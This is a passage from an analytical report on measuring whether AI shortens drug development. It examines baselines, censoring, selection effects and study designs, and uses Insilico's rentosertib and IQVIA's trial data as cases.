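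The start is harder to pin down, because people can reasonably disagree about when a project began. IntuitionLabs reports that *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, an analysis by Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues for the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), found a median of 6.5 years between a company's founding and its entry into Phase I. That interval is too long for any single drug, since a young company may build its software and abandon a few projects first. But a company that spends five years building a design system and one year designing a molecule with it can truthfully report one year, which may even be the fairer figure for its second drug.

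*AI in small-molecule drug discovery* (Jayatunga, Xie and colleagues, 2022) dates programmes from patents, publications and announcements, and describes discovery timelines as "notoriously difficult to measure" from public data. Companies usually file a patent or announce a programme some time after the work begins, so measurements from those dates probably start too late. The development of OpenAI's chip can also be timed in two ways.

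### What the speedup is compared with

Whether Rentosertib's 30 months is a modest or a large speedup depends on the baseline. Live in the Future compares it with six to eight years for traditional discovery, which makes it 2.4 to 3.2 times faster. The review *AI in Drug Discovery* gives the conventional time from target to Phase I as often three to six years, which makes the same 30 months 1.2 to 2.4 times faster.

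Some baselines are also old. In January 2020, the drug companies Sumitomo Dainippon and Exscientia announced that DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, had needed less than 12 months of exploratory research, compared with an average of about 4.5 years. Delphi Digital's *The AI Designed Drug Pipeline*, an investor publication, compares Insilico's programmes from 2021 to 2024 with the same 4.5 years. If conventional chemists have become faster since then, this comparison overstates AI's contribution.

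Whether the target was already known matters more. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes a study by the research arm of IQVIA, a company that runs clinical trials and sells health data. The largest share of the AI-enabled programmes in the study used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target, and a smaller share used AI to find the target. A team working on a known target can skip much of the work of showing that the target matters, and it often has earlier molecules to learn from.

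Suppose a project takes three years with a known target and six with a new one, and the industry splits its projects evenly between the two. The industry average is then 4.5 years. An AI company that picks known targets nine times out of ten will average 3.3 years, 27% less, even if its software doesn't speed up any project.

Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2022 that more than 60% of the targets AI companies had disclosed were enzymes such as kinases, a family that drug makers know well. The largest drug companies had a more even spread. This evidence was thin, because target details were available for only about a quarter of the programmes. Still, a fair baseline for most AI drugs would be recent conventional projects on known targets, and few headline comparisons use one.

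### Which projects companies talk about

Projects vary in length for many reasons, so a company with enough of them will have a fast one. Suppose the time to a clinical candidate is spread evenly between two and five years, with an average of 3.5. A company that runs 20 such projects can expect the fastest to take about two years and two months. If it announces only that one, readers will see a project that took 39% less time than average, even though no new tool shortened it.

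Slow projects can go unreported without anyone hiding them, because companies have no reason to issue a press release about a project that took as long as usual. The drug DSP-1181 got worldwide attention for its quick start, but Sumitomo dropped it in 2022 after it failed to meet its study's criteria, and IntuitionLabs describes it as "quietly abandoned". The review *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* raises a similar worry about trial results, noting that a substantial part of the data on AI drugs comes from company disclosures and not from independent registries.

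A range covering many projects is better evidence than one record, which could come from a lucky project. Delphi Digital reports that more than 20 of Insilico's in-house programmes took 12 to 18 months from programme start to preclinical candidate. This evidence would be stronger if it included the number of programmes that started in the same years but never produced a candidate.

### Projects that have not finished

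Right-censoring is the distortion caused by unfinished projects missing from the data. It can make a large speedup appear when there is none, and it affects new technologies most because their projects are all recent.

Suppose ten projects begin in the same year and will take 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 12 years, an average of 6.8. After six years, only the five shortest have finished, and they took 4.4 years on average. If an analyst compares them with ten older projects that had the same ten durations but have all finished, the new ones seem to take 35% less time.

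The analyst can avoid this mistake by comparing the share of each group that finished within six years of starting. That share is half for both groups, so the speedup disappears. More refined methods, known as survival analysis, use the information that an unfinished project has taken at least six years so far. No method can recover the average duration from these data, because it depends on how long the slow half will take. The median can be estimated sooner, because half of the projects have already finished.

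According to Haque and colleagues' figures, as reported by IntuitionLabs, 117 AI-enabled drugs had entered human trials, of which 60 had completed Phase I and only eight had completed Phase II. An average Phase II time for AI drugs would rest on those eight, which must have started early or moved quickly. Data on young companies are censored in the same way. Most of the AI companies that Jayatunga and colleagues studied were less than ten years old, and a company founded in 2016 could not have had a seven-year programme to report by early 2022.

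Looking only at projects still under way causes the opposite error. Suppose a company starts one two-year project and one eight-year project every year. The average project takes 5 years. But at any moment the company has two short projects and eight long ones running, so an analyst who samples only those will overestimate the average at 6.8 years.

Failed projects need separate treatment, since a drug that a company drops in Phase II never gets an end-to-end time. If companies tend to drop slow projects, the completed ones will look faster than projects overall. Late reporting also leaves a gap in the data, though a smaller one. Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026), which counts finished trials from registries and press releases, warns that the 2025 US government shutdown reportedly delayed the posting of trial records and may have affected its figures for the fourth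 quarter of 2025.

### Changes in the mix of projects

An average can rise while every part of it stays the same or falls, as happened with clinical trials in 2025. Cancer trials recruit patients more slowly than other trials. According to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), cancer trials recruited faster in 2025, but trial durations rose overall because cancer made up a larger share of the trials that completed recruitment. The median recruitment time rose to more than 16 months, which IQVIA attributes largely to the volume of cancer trials.

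Round numbers, not IQVIA's, show how this works:

| | Recruitment, cancer trials | Recruitment, other trials | Cancer's share of trials | Average, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 24 months | 12 months | 30% | 15.6 months |
| Second year | 22 months | 12 months | 50% | 17 months |

Recruitment got faster for cancer trials and stayed level for all others, but the average trial took 1.4 months longer. If cancer's share of trials had stayed at 30%, the average would have fallen to 15 months. Someone using the last column to test whether a new recruitment tool works would get the wrong answer.

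This matters for AI drugs because many of them are cancer drugs. The review *Computer-aided drug discovery* attributes this largely to the good data on kinases, and warns against concluding that AI works better in cancer. If AI programmes lean towards kinases and cancer, a comparison with the industry average will make them look faster in the laboratory, where the targets are familiar, and slower in trials, where recruiting patients takes longer. AI itself may also change the mix of projects. A company that trusts its new tools may take on harder targets, and its average project could then take longer even if AI shortened each one.

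### What counts as an AI drug

Measuring how fast AI drugs move through development requires deciding which drugs count as AI drugs, and published counts differ widely. AI can help find a target, design a molecule, predict how it will behave or choose a disease for it. Regulators have no category for any of these uses, and IntuitionLabs points out that the US trial registry does not mark which drugs came from AI.

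The best-documented recent counts come from Haque's team. The ASCO analysis found 117 drugs at 63 companies. The count mentioned earlier also started at 117 drugs and had reached 129 by March 2026, at 69 companies according to Ya Libnan, so 117 and 129 are probably successive counts of the same kind.

Other pages give 173 or more, but the source of 173 is hard to trace. Live in the Future credits a site called humAI.blog. Hamza (2026), in *AI Drug Discovery in 2026*, credits Healthcare Discovery and splits the drugs into about 94 in Phase I, 56 in Phase II and 15 in Phase III, which adds up to only 165. IntuitionLabs found 173 at a third outlet, Medspark, and an estimate of about 175 at a fourth. Neither Live in the Future nor Hamza lists the drugs, and IntuitionLabs warns that the publishers used their own classifications, which nobody has reconciled with the ASCO analysis.

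Haque's team counted drugs that had entered human trials, which on a natural reading includes those that companies later dropped. The 173 is supposed to be the number in development now, so with the same definition it should be the smaller figure. Since it is larger, the trackers must be using a much looser definition or counting something else, such as separate trials of one drug.

Medspark's claim of rapid growth has a similar problem. It says the total rose from about two dozen in late 2023 to over 173. But according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals*, a 2024 analysis in the journal *Drug Discovery Today* found 67 AI-discovered molecules in trials, and 24 drugs whose targets AI had discovered. The review *Technological and industrial trends in China's pharmaceutical sector* also gives 67 for 2023. Medspark's "two dozen" may be the narrower count of 24. If so, part of the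 sevenfold growth comes from a change in definition.

When the first end-to-end development time for an AI drug becomes available may depend on whether zasocitinib counts as one. Nimbus Therapeutics found this psoriasis pill, which Takeda now owns, by using physics-based simulation and machine learning against a known target. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Nimbus's R&D president, Peter Tummino, would not call it the first AI-approved drug. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, and the US Food and Drug Administration should decide on it in early 2027. If zasocitinib counts, the first end-to-end time will be about seven years from compound to decision. Otherwise, the first such figure probably won't be available until near the end of the decade. Even if the drug counts, its quick path may be due more to the disease than to the software, since its main trials could measure the benefit after 16 weeks.

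### Study designs, from strongest to weakest

Validating an AI model is different from measuring a speedup with any of these designs. This Week in Cheminformatics' *Thirty Three* summarises a paper in which Andreas Bender and others argue that validating a model does not validate the process around it. A model may predict very well whether a molecule will bind to its target but save no time, for instance if chemists would have made and tested the same molecules anyway.

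In a randomised trial, chance decides which projects use AI, so the two groups should have similar targets, diseases and teams, and both run over the same years. This removes most of the errors above. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has randomised programming tasks, but whole drug projects would be hard to randomise because a trial would need so many. By a common rule of thumb, if project lengths typically vary by 40% around their average and AI cuts them by 20%, each group needs about 64 finished projects to detect the difference reliably. If one project in ten succeeds, each group would need to start with 640. The total of 1,280 is about ten times the number of AI-enabled drugs that Haque's team found in clinical trials. The result would arrive more than a decade later, by which time the AI would be long out of date.

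A randomised trial can also measure the speedup correctly for its own projects but overstate it for a whole industry. If only a few projects use AI, they reach the next step early and don't have to queue. Once every project uses it, they all arrive together, a queue forms, and by Little's law the wait grows with it.

**Staggered adoption.** Here a company gives a tool to some teams before others, and researchers compare the early teams with those still waiting. Suppose one site cuts its design stage from 40 weeks to 30 after getting the tool, while a site without it goes from 40 to 36. The tool then gets credit for six weeks, and the other four reflect whatever sped up both sites. This works if the order of the rollout has nothing to do with how fast the sites were going to improve, which fails if the keenest teams go first. The comparison also ends when the last team gets the tool. A two-year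 rollout can show what happens to stages that last months, but it can hardly show anything about a path of 13.5 years. (MIT has disavowed a well-known study of materials scientists that claimed a rollout of this kind.)

In matched-cohort studies, researchers pair projects that already used AI with similar ones that did not. Roland compares AI-enabled programmes at small companies with other programmes at companies of the same type and size, and counts a programme as AI-enabled only if its use of AI was verified. This removes the difference between small and large companies, but the two groups may not have had equally familiar targets. Roland reports that most of the AI group worked on molecules, usually for known targets. It found a difference in early success rates but no sign yet of a gain in overall speed.

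Matching more closely soon leaves too few drugs to compare. Sorting 129 drugs by two kinds of target, three disease groups, three types of molecule and three starting periods makes 54 categories, with two or three drugs in each on average. Even so, a matched cohort that counts unfinished projects properly is probably the best evidence on end-to-end time that anyone can get in the next several years, because it can follow projects that began long ago.

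**Before-and-after comparisons.** Most company figures are before-and-after comparisons, including Novo Nordisk's drop from eight design rounds to three. These are reliable only if nothing else changed. But Applied Clinical Trials (2026), using IQVIA's figures, reports that the industry-wide clinical path took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025. A company that bought an AI tool at the end of 2023 and only matched the industry average could have announced a saving of nearly ten months after one year, but a year later its clinical path would have been longer than before it bought the tool. Companies also tend to buy new tools after a bad spell, which often ends on its own.

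A before-and-after figure is more convincing when the change is too large and sudden for gradual changes in other conditions to explain, or when the figure covers every project in both periods. This kind of comparison works best for single tasks measured a few weeks apart, because little else changes in that time.

Surveys are a cheap and reasonable way to learn who uses AI and for what, but they don't measure time saved. Quartz's *Optimism for AI-powered drug discovery is rising* describes a survey of people in the drug industry in which 48% called themselves heavy users of AI, but only 15% said it was doing transformative work in R&D today. Three-quarters expected it to transform drug discovery by 2030. People can be wrong even about work they have just finished, as METR's programmers were about their own speed, and hardly anyone in the drug industry has yet taken a project from first idea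 to a drug on sale with today's AI.

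## Drugs: the time from target to clinical candidate

Most claims that AI speeds up drug development concern the stage between choosing a target and naming a clinical candidate. A company has more control over this stage than over any later one, because the work needs no patients and no regulator's permission. Much of it is a loop in which chemists design molecules, make them, test them, and use the results to design the next batch.

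### The design, make and test loop

A drug has to meet many requirements at once. It must bind tightly to its target and mostly leave similar proteins alone. It must dissolve, reach the right part of the body and last long enough to work before the liver breaks it down. Chemists rarely get all of this in their first molecule, and a change that fixes one fault often causes another, so a project needs several rounds of design and testing.

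Rentosertib, Insilico's drug for lung scarring, is the best-documented example of AI in this loop. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company's software ranked possible targets and put an enzyme called TNIK at the top. Thirty generative models then ran in parallel, sharing scores, to design molecules that would fit a pocket in the enzyme. The team chose which molecules to make partly by how easy they were to synthesise. Generating molecules replaced the traditional way of finding a starting point, which is to test a large library of existing compounds against the protein.

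The first rounds produced molecules that bound TNIK strongly but broke down quickly in liver extracts, blocked liver enzymes that clear other drugs, and barely dissolved. Further rounds fixed these problems. Scannell described companies in the 1980s and 1990s that perfected binding first and discovered the other faults too late. Insilico's models also achieved strong binding first, but its chemists found the faults while they could still change the molecule.

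AI did not make the tests faster. One cell test took eight days from placing the cells in the dish to the final measurement. In mice, the researchers damaged the lungs with a chemical and measured lung function on day 21. They treated rats for three weeks, starting a week after the damage. AI does not change how fast scar tissue forms, so it saves time here only when it lets a team run a test fewer times. Making the molecules is also physical work, and Insilico used outside laboratories for much of the making and testing.

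AI should therefore shorten the loop mainly by reducing the number of rounds. Rounds can also get shorter without AI, through robots, better scheduling or a faster contract laboratory.

### What the large drug companies report

The clearest figure from a large company is Novartis's. In the Reuters article that Ya Libnan republished, Fiona Marshall said the average time from project start to drug candidate had fallen from three years to between 18 months and two years. This is more useful than a record time because it is an average with a stated start and end. But the article does not give the number of projects, the years they cover or how many had familiar targets.

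In the World Economic Forum's *Here's how AI is reshaping drug discovery*, Novartis scientists cautiously describe three uses of AI as steps in a "much longer journey". One is predicting which molecules will prove unsafe, so that the company can stop work on them earlier. This frees chemists for other projects, which raises throughput but doesn't shorten the projects that succeed.

The most dramatic figure is Novo Nordisk's cut from 64 weeks to 12, which covers only the loop. Running three rounds instead of eight at the old pace would have taken 24 weeks, and running all eight at the new pace would have taken 32. The reduction in rounds, which is easier to credit to AI, accounts for the larger part of the saving. But Novo did not tell Reuters how many molecules each round contains, and fewer rounds may not mean less chemistry. Three rounds of 130 molecules would involve about as much as eight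 rounds of 50.

The loop is now more than five times faster, but the whole stage would speed up much less. If Novo's projects used to take three years from start to candidate, as Novartis's did, saving 52 weeks would leave two years and make the stage 1.5 times faster. That matches the cautious end of Novartis's range, so the two companies' figures look consistent.

Sanofi's figure is a forecast by Matt Truppo, who expects to save 20% to 25% of the time within two years. That would be seven to nine months of a three-year stage, less than Novartis says it has already saved. One reason may be that Truppo was talking about a portfolio of more than 100 programmes. He told Reuters that a model "breaks down very quickly" without data to train it, and that it may take some time to extend the gains beyond the diseases where Sanofi has the most data of its own. A company that reported only on the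 diseases where it has the most data would show a larger gain.

AstraZeneca gave Reuters no time figure, though its executive Sharon Barr said the company uses AI in every part of discovery and development. Bristol Myers Squibb said that one of its sickle cell drugs would not exist without its AI systems. If true, that may matter more to patients than saving a few months, but it doesn't show whether AI saves time.

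The largest number comes from a survey of 80 drug industry leaders and insiders by the investment bank TD Cowen. They reported that AI was cutting preclinical costs and timelines by as much as 70%, according to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026). That is the top of the range, so the typical answer was presumably lower. Discovery and preclinical testing together take 5.5 years in the breakdown used earlier, so a 70% cut to both would leave about 20 months. None of the company figures above suggests a saving that large.

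All of these figures are self-reports from people who run the programmes or work in the industry. None of the companies showed Reuters the list of projects behind its number.

### Insilico's benchmarks

Insilico Medicine has published more about its timelines than the large companies have. Its post about rentosertib, *AI Meets IPF*, gives an average of 13 months from project start to clinical candidate and compares it with an industry average of 2.5 to 4 years. Fierce Biotech's *Insilico Medicine provides benchmark timelines from its 22 AI-designed drug candidates* reports that the average covers 22 programmes from 2021 to 2024. The fastest, a cancer drug developed with Fosun Pharma, took nine months. On average, the company made about 70 molecules before choosing one.

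The number of molecules a project makes before finding a candidate may be better evidence that AI helps than the time it takes. A company with enough money can shorten a project by making hundreds of compounds at once, but that does not lower the count. If Insilico regularly finds a candidate after 70 molecules, its software or its chemists are choosing well. Familiar targets also need fewer molecules, so the figure would be more persuasive if compared with the count for conventional projects on equally familiar targets.

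By July 2026 the benchmarks had changed a little, with Insilico Medicine (2026) reporting 31 candidates, an average of "12 to 18 months" and 60 to 200 molecules per programme. An average given as a range is hard to interpret. Later programmes may have taken longer, or the company may now be quoting the range across programmes, although the nine-month project would fall outside it.

Insilico also told Fierce Biotech that every candidate had advanced to the studies needed before human trials, except those it had dropped voluntarily "for strategic reasons". Because the company decides which reasons are strategic, this success rate would almost certainly be 100% however good the candidates were.

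Each company sets its own standard for naming a clinical candidate. A company that lowers its standard will name candidates sooner, but they may later fail in animal tests. A company can't as easily get permission to test a drug in people sooner by lowering its own standard, because a regulator grants that permission. Insilico had it for 13 of its 31 candidates in July 2026. Some of the other 18 were probably too recent to have it, so the count doesn't show whether many have stalled. Sorting the candidates by the year Insilico named them would show whether they have.

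The company has a commercial interest in these numbers, since it sells its target-finding software to others as well as developing its own drugs.

### Rentosertib's calendar

Insilico Medicine's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* dates the candidate to February 2021, 18 months after the software identified TNIK, so the project began in about August 2019. The other dates come from the company's later announcements, except the last, which comes from the trial registry.

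| Part of the project | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Target choice to clinical candidate | August 2019 to February 2021 | 18 |
| Candidate to first human dose | February 2021 to late 2021 | about 10 |
| First human trials, and the wait for Phase IIa | Late 2021 to June 2023 | about 18 |
| Phase IIa | June 2023 to August 2024 | 14 |
| End of Phase IIa to first Phase III dose | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 |
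| Phase III to main results (expected) | September 2026 to October 2029 | 37 |

The first people to take rentosertib received a tiny dose in an Australian study that measured how the body handles the drug. Phase I trials followed in New Zealand, with 78 healthy volunteers, and in China. Insilico usually gives 30 months as the time from project start to clinical testing. That period would end in about February 2022, so its endpoint is probably the New Zealand trial rather than the Australian study.

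#### The Phase IIa result

The Phase IIa trial enrolled 71 patients in China with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung-scarring disease. It randomly assigned them to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about equally common in all groups.

The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, which normally falls as the disease advances. The 18 patients on the highest single daily dose, 60 mg, gained 98.4 ml on average, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from 10.9 to 185.9 ml. The 17 on placebo lost 20.3 ml on average, with an interval from a loss of 116.1 ml to a gain of 75.6 ml. The paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025.

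The 98.4 ml is the change from the patients' own starting point, although the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development from Empirical Screening* describes it as a gain over placebo. The gap between the two groups is about 119 ml. The uncertainty, roughly calculated from the two intervals, is about 125 ml in either direction, so the trial cannot quite rule out that the drug made no difference. Individual readings also vary a lot. Two patients' readings each changed by more than 600 ml between screening and the start of treatment.

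The medical news outlet AJMC reported that quality-of-life results were "largely inconclusive", and the investigators called for longer and larger trials. The result justified a larger trial, but it is weak evidence that the drug works.

#### How much of the calendar AI could shorten

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first Phase III dose in September 2026, 85 months after the target was chosen. The 18 months from target to candidate were 21% of that time. If the main results arrive on time in October 2029, the total will be 122 months, and the candidate stage will be 15% of it. Regulatory review would lengthen the total and reduce that share further.

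If a conventional team would have needed 30 to 48 months, the industry range Insilico gives, then AI saved 12 to 30 months and shortened the path from target to Phase III results by 9% to 20%. Even if AI had found the candidate instantly, the results would not arrive until April 2028.

In Phase IIa, each patient took the drug for less than three months, but the trial lasted 14 months because the hospitals needed nine months to enrol everyone. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told the trade publication GEN that the company chose China for its many patients and very efficient enrolment. A similar trial in the United States was still recruiting when the Chinese results appeared in *Nature Medicine*, ten months after the last Chinese patient finished. Insilico probably saved months by choosing China, independently of its software.

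The 25-month gap between the two trials was the longest part of the project so far. It would have been longer if Insilico had run the Phase IIb trial it first had in mind. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company decided to go straight to Phase III in China while preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong. Halving the gap would have saved about a year, as much as AI saved on the most cautious estimate above.

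The Phase III trial will treat 320 patients for 52 weeks. That leaves about 25 of the 37 months for enrolment, which would require about 13 patients a month. Phase IIa enrolled about eight a month. At that rate, enrolment would take 40 months and the results would slip by about 15 months, to early 2031. That delay would be nearly as long as the 18 months Insilico took to reach a candidate, though adding hospitals could prevent it.

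### What a team without AI could manage

Published baselines vary for both rentosertib's 18 months from target to clinical candidate and its 30 months to human trials. When Insilico announced the candidate in February 2021, *Startup says A.I. helped it find treatment for rare lung disease* (Kahn, 2021) reported that the company compared the 18 months with a process that often takes more than four years. The review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* uses three to five years. Insilico's own range now starts at 2.5 years. Depending on the baseline, the 18 months could be 1.7 to 3.3 times as fast as usual.

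Rentosertib also had more prior work behind it than "novel target" suggests. Nobody had studied TNIK as a treatment target in this lung disease, but cancer researchers had been working on the enzyme for years. Ren and colleagues used published crystal structures of it, and other groups had already made at least three molecules that block it. One of these had reduced scarring-related changes in lung cancer cells. Insilico's software had settings that favoured targets small molecules can reach, and it took account of whether crystal structures existed. A chemist using conventional methods to target TNIK in 2019 would have known the shape of its binding pocket and had existing molecules to start from.

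AI's more distinctive contribution was therefore the choice of target. Ren and colleagues tested the target-finding software by training it on data published before a certain date and checking whether it could predict which targets drug companies would take up afterwards. This measures how well the software anticipates the industry's interests, but most of the industry's targets fail, so the test provides little evidence about whether TNIK is a good one.

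Conventional teams can also be very fast with ample funding. Pfizer's chemists began work on an oral Covid drug in March 2020, had made nirmatrelvir (the main ingredient of Paxlovid) by July, and gave it to the first volunteers in February 2021. They mainly used established methods for designing a molecule to fit a protein's structure. They knew the target from the 2003 SARS outbreak, had an earlier Pfizer molecule to start from, and had the resources of one of the world's largest drug companies in a pandemic. Few projects have all of these advantages. But Pfizer reached a human trial in 11 months, against more than two years for rentosertib, so a well-funded team with a known target and a good starting molecule can match the fastest times that AI companies report.

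An equally well-funded team doing an ordinary project would fall between Pfizer's crash programme and the industry average. For a known target, the fairest baseline is probably 30 months, the low end of Insilico's range. The company's 13-month average is 17 months shorter. Novartis reports saving 12 to 18 months, Novo Nordisk's loop saves 12, and Sanofi's forecast implies a saving of seven to nine months on a three-year stage. These companies measured different things, and all have reasons to exaggerate, but a saving of about a year per successful project, or about 7% of a 13.5-year path, seems plausible. Contract laboratories and automation probably account for some of it.

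AI could save more time on projects with new targets, because biologists can spend years deciding which protein matters in a disease. Rentosertib, Insilico's drug targeting TNIK, is the most advanced test of this. If TNIK is the wrong target, AI will have sped up work on a drug that never reaches patients, and Insilico will not know until the Phase III results arrive.

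## Drugs: clinical trial times and success rates

Saving a year in the laboratory gets a drug to patients a year sooner only if the drug works and its human trials take no longer than before. The most widely quoted figures on trial times come from the IQVIA Institute, which also has the best recent data on how often AI-enabled drugs succeed.

### How long the clinical path takes

The IQVIA Institute measures how long drug programmes take from the start of Phase I to regulatory approval. *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (Roland, 2025) defines a programme as one drug for one disease, so a drug tested against two diseases counts twice. IQVIA (2026) reports a median of ten years for 2025.

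The institute publishes these figures every year and revises the older ones. Applied Clinical Trials gives numbers from the 2026 edition, and Roland gives numbers from the previous one.

| Measure | Edition | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I start to approval (years) | 2026 | 10 | 9.7 | 8.9 | 10 |
| Phase I start to approval (years) | 2025 | 10.1 | – | 9.3 | – |
| Time to enrol a trial (months) | 2026 | – | – | 14.9 | 16.3 |
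| Time to enrol a trial (months) | 2025 | – | 16.2 | 15.9 | – |
| Gaps between trials, in total (months) | 2025 | 32 | – | 17 | – |

Between the two editions, the institute lowered its figure for 2024 by nearly five months and its enrolment time for that year by one month. If next year it lowers the 2025 figure by as much and leaves the 2024 figure unchanged, more than a third of the apparent slowdown will disappear.

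Some of the yearly movement is probably chance. If the median rested on 100 programmes whose lengths typically differed from the average by four years, it would often move by half a year or more from one year to the next, even if drug development had not changed. The safest reading is that the clinical path has taken nine to ten years since 2022, with no clear trend. Roland also describes a broad rise since 2015, which chance is less likely to explain.

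The 2025 slowdown came partly from longer gaps between trials, which the IQVIA Institute reports grew by three months. Added to the previous year's 17 months, that makes about 20, or a sixth of the ten years. Enrolment also took longer, largely because cancer trials made up more of the total. According to IQVIA, trials became slightly simpler, with fewer eligibility criteria and slightly fewer participants, so complexity does not explain the delay. Brian O'Dwyer, the IQVIA president who wrote the article in Applied Clinical Trials, blames the gaps on late decisions and poor preparation for the next trial, both problems that IQVIA sells help with.

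IQVIA also publishes a productivity index that combines success rates, trial complexity and trial duration. The index was consistently above 15 until 2019. It rose from 10.9 in 2023 to 11.7 in 2024 because more drugs passed Phase III, even though trials took longer. A rise in the index is therefore not evidence that drugs are moving through trials faster.

### Why these figures can't settle the question about AI

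IQVIA starts timing at Phase I, so its figure leaves out the discovery stage. Even if AI halved the time to a clinical candidate at every company, the ten-year figure would not change.

Most of these drugs entered trials too early for AI to have shortened them. A programme that won approval in 2025 after ten years entered Phase I in about 2015, three years before the first version of AlphaFold. At the same pace, a drug designed with 2025 tools that entered Phase I in 2026 would win approval in about 2036.

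AI-enabled drugs are also too few to shift an industry-wide median. Haque's team found 129 that had entered human trials by March 2026, while Roland counts 5,318 trial starts in 2024 alone.

Tools that help run trials could have an effect much sooner. A trial that finished enrolling in 2025 after 16 months opened in 2023 or 2024, so enrolment time is a more up-to-date test of AI that finds patients. Enrolment got slower overall in 2025 but slightly faster in cancer trials. Neither change is strong evidence about the tools' effect, because measuring that requires comparing trials that used them with similar trials that did not.

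The ten-year figure is therefore consistent with AI having helped a little, done nothing or made things slightly worse. But the figure makes it very unlikely that AI has already cut years from clinical development across the industry, and IQVIA does not suggest that it has.

### What Phase I and Phase II test

In Phase I, researchers give the drug to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers. They check its safety and measure how much of it reaches the blood and how long it stays there. Phase II, the first real test of benefit, involves up to several hundred patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) estimates that about 70% of drugs move on from Phase I and about 33% from Phase II, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

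The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains why Phase I and Phase II success rates can change separately. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, while Phase II mostly tests the target hypothesis, the belief that acting on a particular protein will help people with a particular disease.

Suppose a company wrongly believes that a certain enzyme drives a disease. Its chemists might design a pill that people absorb well, that blocks nearly all of the enzyme all day and that causes no side effects. The pill would pass Phase I easily and then fail to help patients in Phase II. A worse-designed molecule against the same enzyme might have failed in Phase I, and the company would have lost less money.

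AI has more data to learn from in chemistry than in biology. Shaywitz notes in Timmerman Report that public databases hold more than a million molecules known to act on some target, while only thousands of drugs are on the market. Chemists can also test a predicted molecule in the laboratory fairly quickly, but testing a prediction about whether patients will get better may take years. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, compares the result to getting good at making keys, often for the wrong locks. She also notes that about a quarter of all drug-target pairs in the 2024 pipeline involved just 37 targets, and that far fewer new targets enter the pipeline each year than a decade ago. Koller has a stake in this argument because her company works on finding better targets, but the crowding she describes matches Booth's count.

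Failures don't divide neatly between molecule and target, though. According to Koller's own review of the evidence, a drug can also fail in Phase II because too little of it reaches the diseased tissue, which better chemistry can fix, or because the trial was badly designed.

Zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill mentioned earlier, blocks the same protein as Sotyktu, a pill that Bristol Myers Squibb launched for psoriasis in 2022. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that in a direct comparison, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients by week 16, compared with 14% for Sotyktu. Since the two drugs share a target, the difference presumably comes from the molecules and their doses. A better molecule can therefore also improve results in late trials, but mainly for diseases that already have a target known to work.

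### How AI-enabled drugs have done

Jayatunga and colleagues published the first substantial count of results in the journal *Drug Discovery Today* in 2024. They searched the pipelines of more than 100 AI companies and found 75 drugs that had entered trials since 2015. According to the review *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, 21 of the 24 drugs that had finished Phase I had succeeded, as had four of the ten that had finished Phase II. People usually quote these results as success rates of 80% to 90% in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II. Another review, *Redefining drug discovery*, gives the historical Phase I rate as 40% to 65%.

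With so few drugs, the true success rates could be quite different from the observed ones. By a standard calculation, 21 successes out of 24 in Phase I are consistent with a true rate between about 69% and 96%, so luck alone probably doesn't explain that result. Four out of ten in Phase II is consistent with a true rate between about 17% and 69%. Even if AI had halved the usual Phase II rate or raised it by half, the study might not have detected the change.

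The Phase I success rate may also be high partly because the count included repurposed drugs, which are existing medicines for which AI had suggested a new use. Doctors have often given such drugs to people before, so they should do well in a safety trial however good the AI is. The rate also depends on how success is defined. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* reports that DSP-1181, the drug known for its short discovery time, had a favourable safety profile in Phase I, but Sumitomo dropped it. It would therefore count as a success if judged by its safety results and as a failure if judged by whether it moved on to the next phase.

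In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, a summary on the Boston Consulting Group's website, Jayanth suggests that AI could also improve results in Phase II and III. Four successes out of ten don't support that hope, and the count is nearly three years old. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, 67 of the 75 drugs were still in trials in 2023.

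#### IQVIA's 2026 comparison

The best current evidence is IQVIA's matched comparison of AI-enabled and other programmes at small companies, which Roland described in May 2026. Over the most recent three years, the AI-enabled programmes had a Phase I success rate of 75%. They did about as well as the others in Phase II, and too few have finished Phase III to analyse.

Roland takes the Phase II result as a sign that the Phase I gain is a real improvement in the number of usable drugs. If AI were merely helping weak drugs pass Phase I, more of them would fail in Phase II, but the success rate there hasn't dropped. The reasoning is sound, but Roland warns that the group of verified AI programmes is small, so a modest drop could go unnoticed. Success rates for the industry as a whole did not change from the previous year.

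Roland calls the Phase I advantage substantial but doesn't give the comparison group's success rate, which determines the size of the advantage. A 75% rate is a gain of 10 to 35 points over the historical range of 40% to 65%, and of five points over the FDA's 70%.

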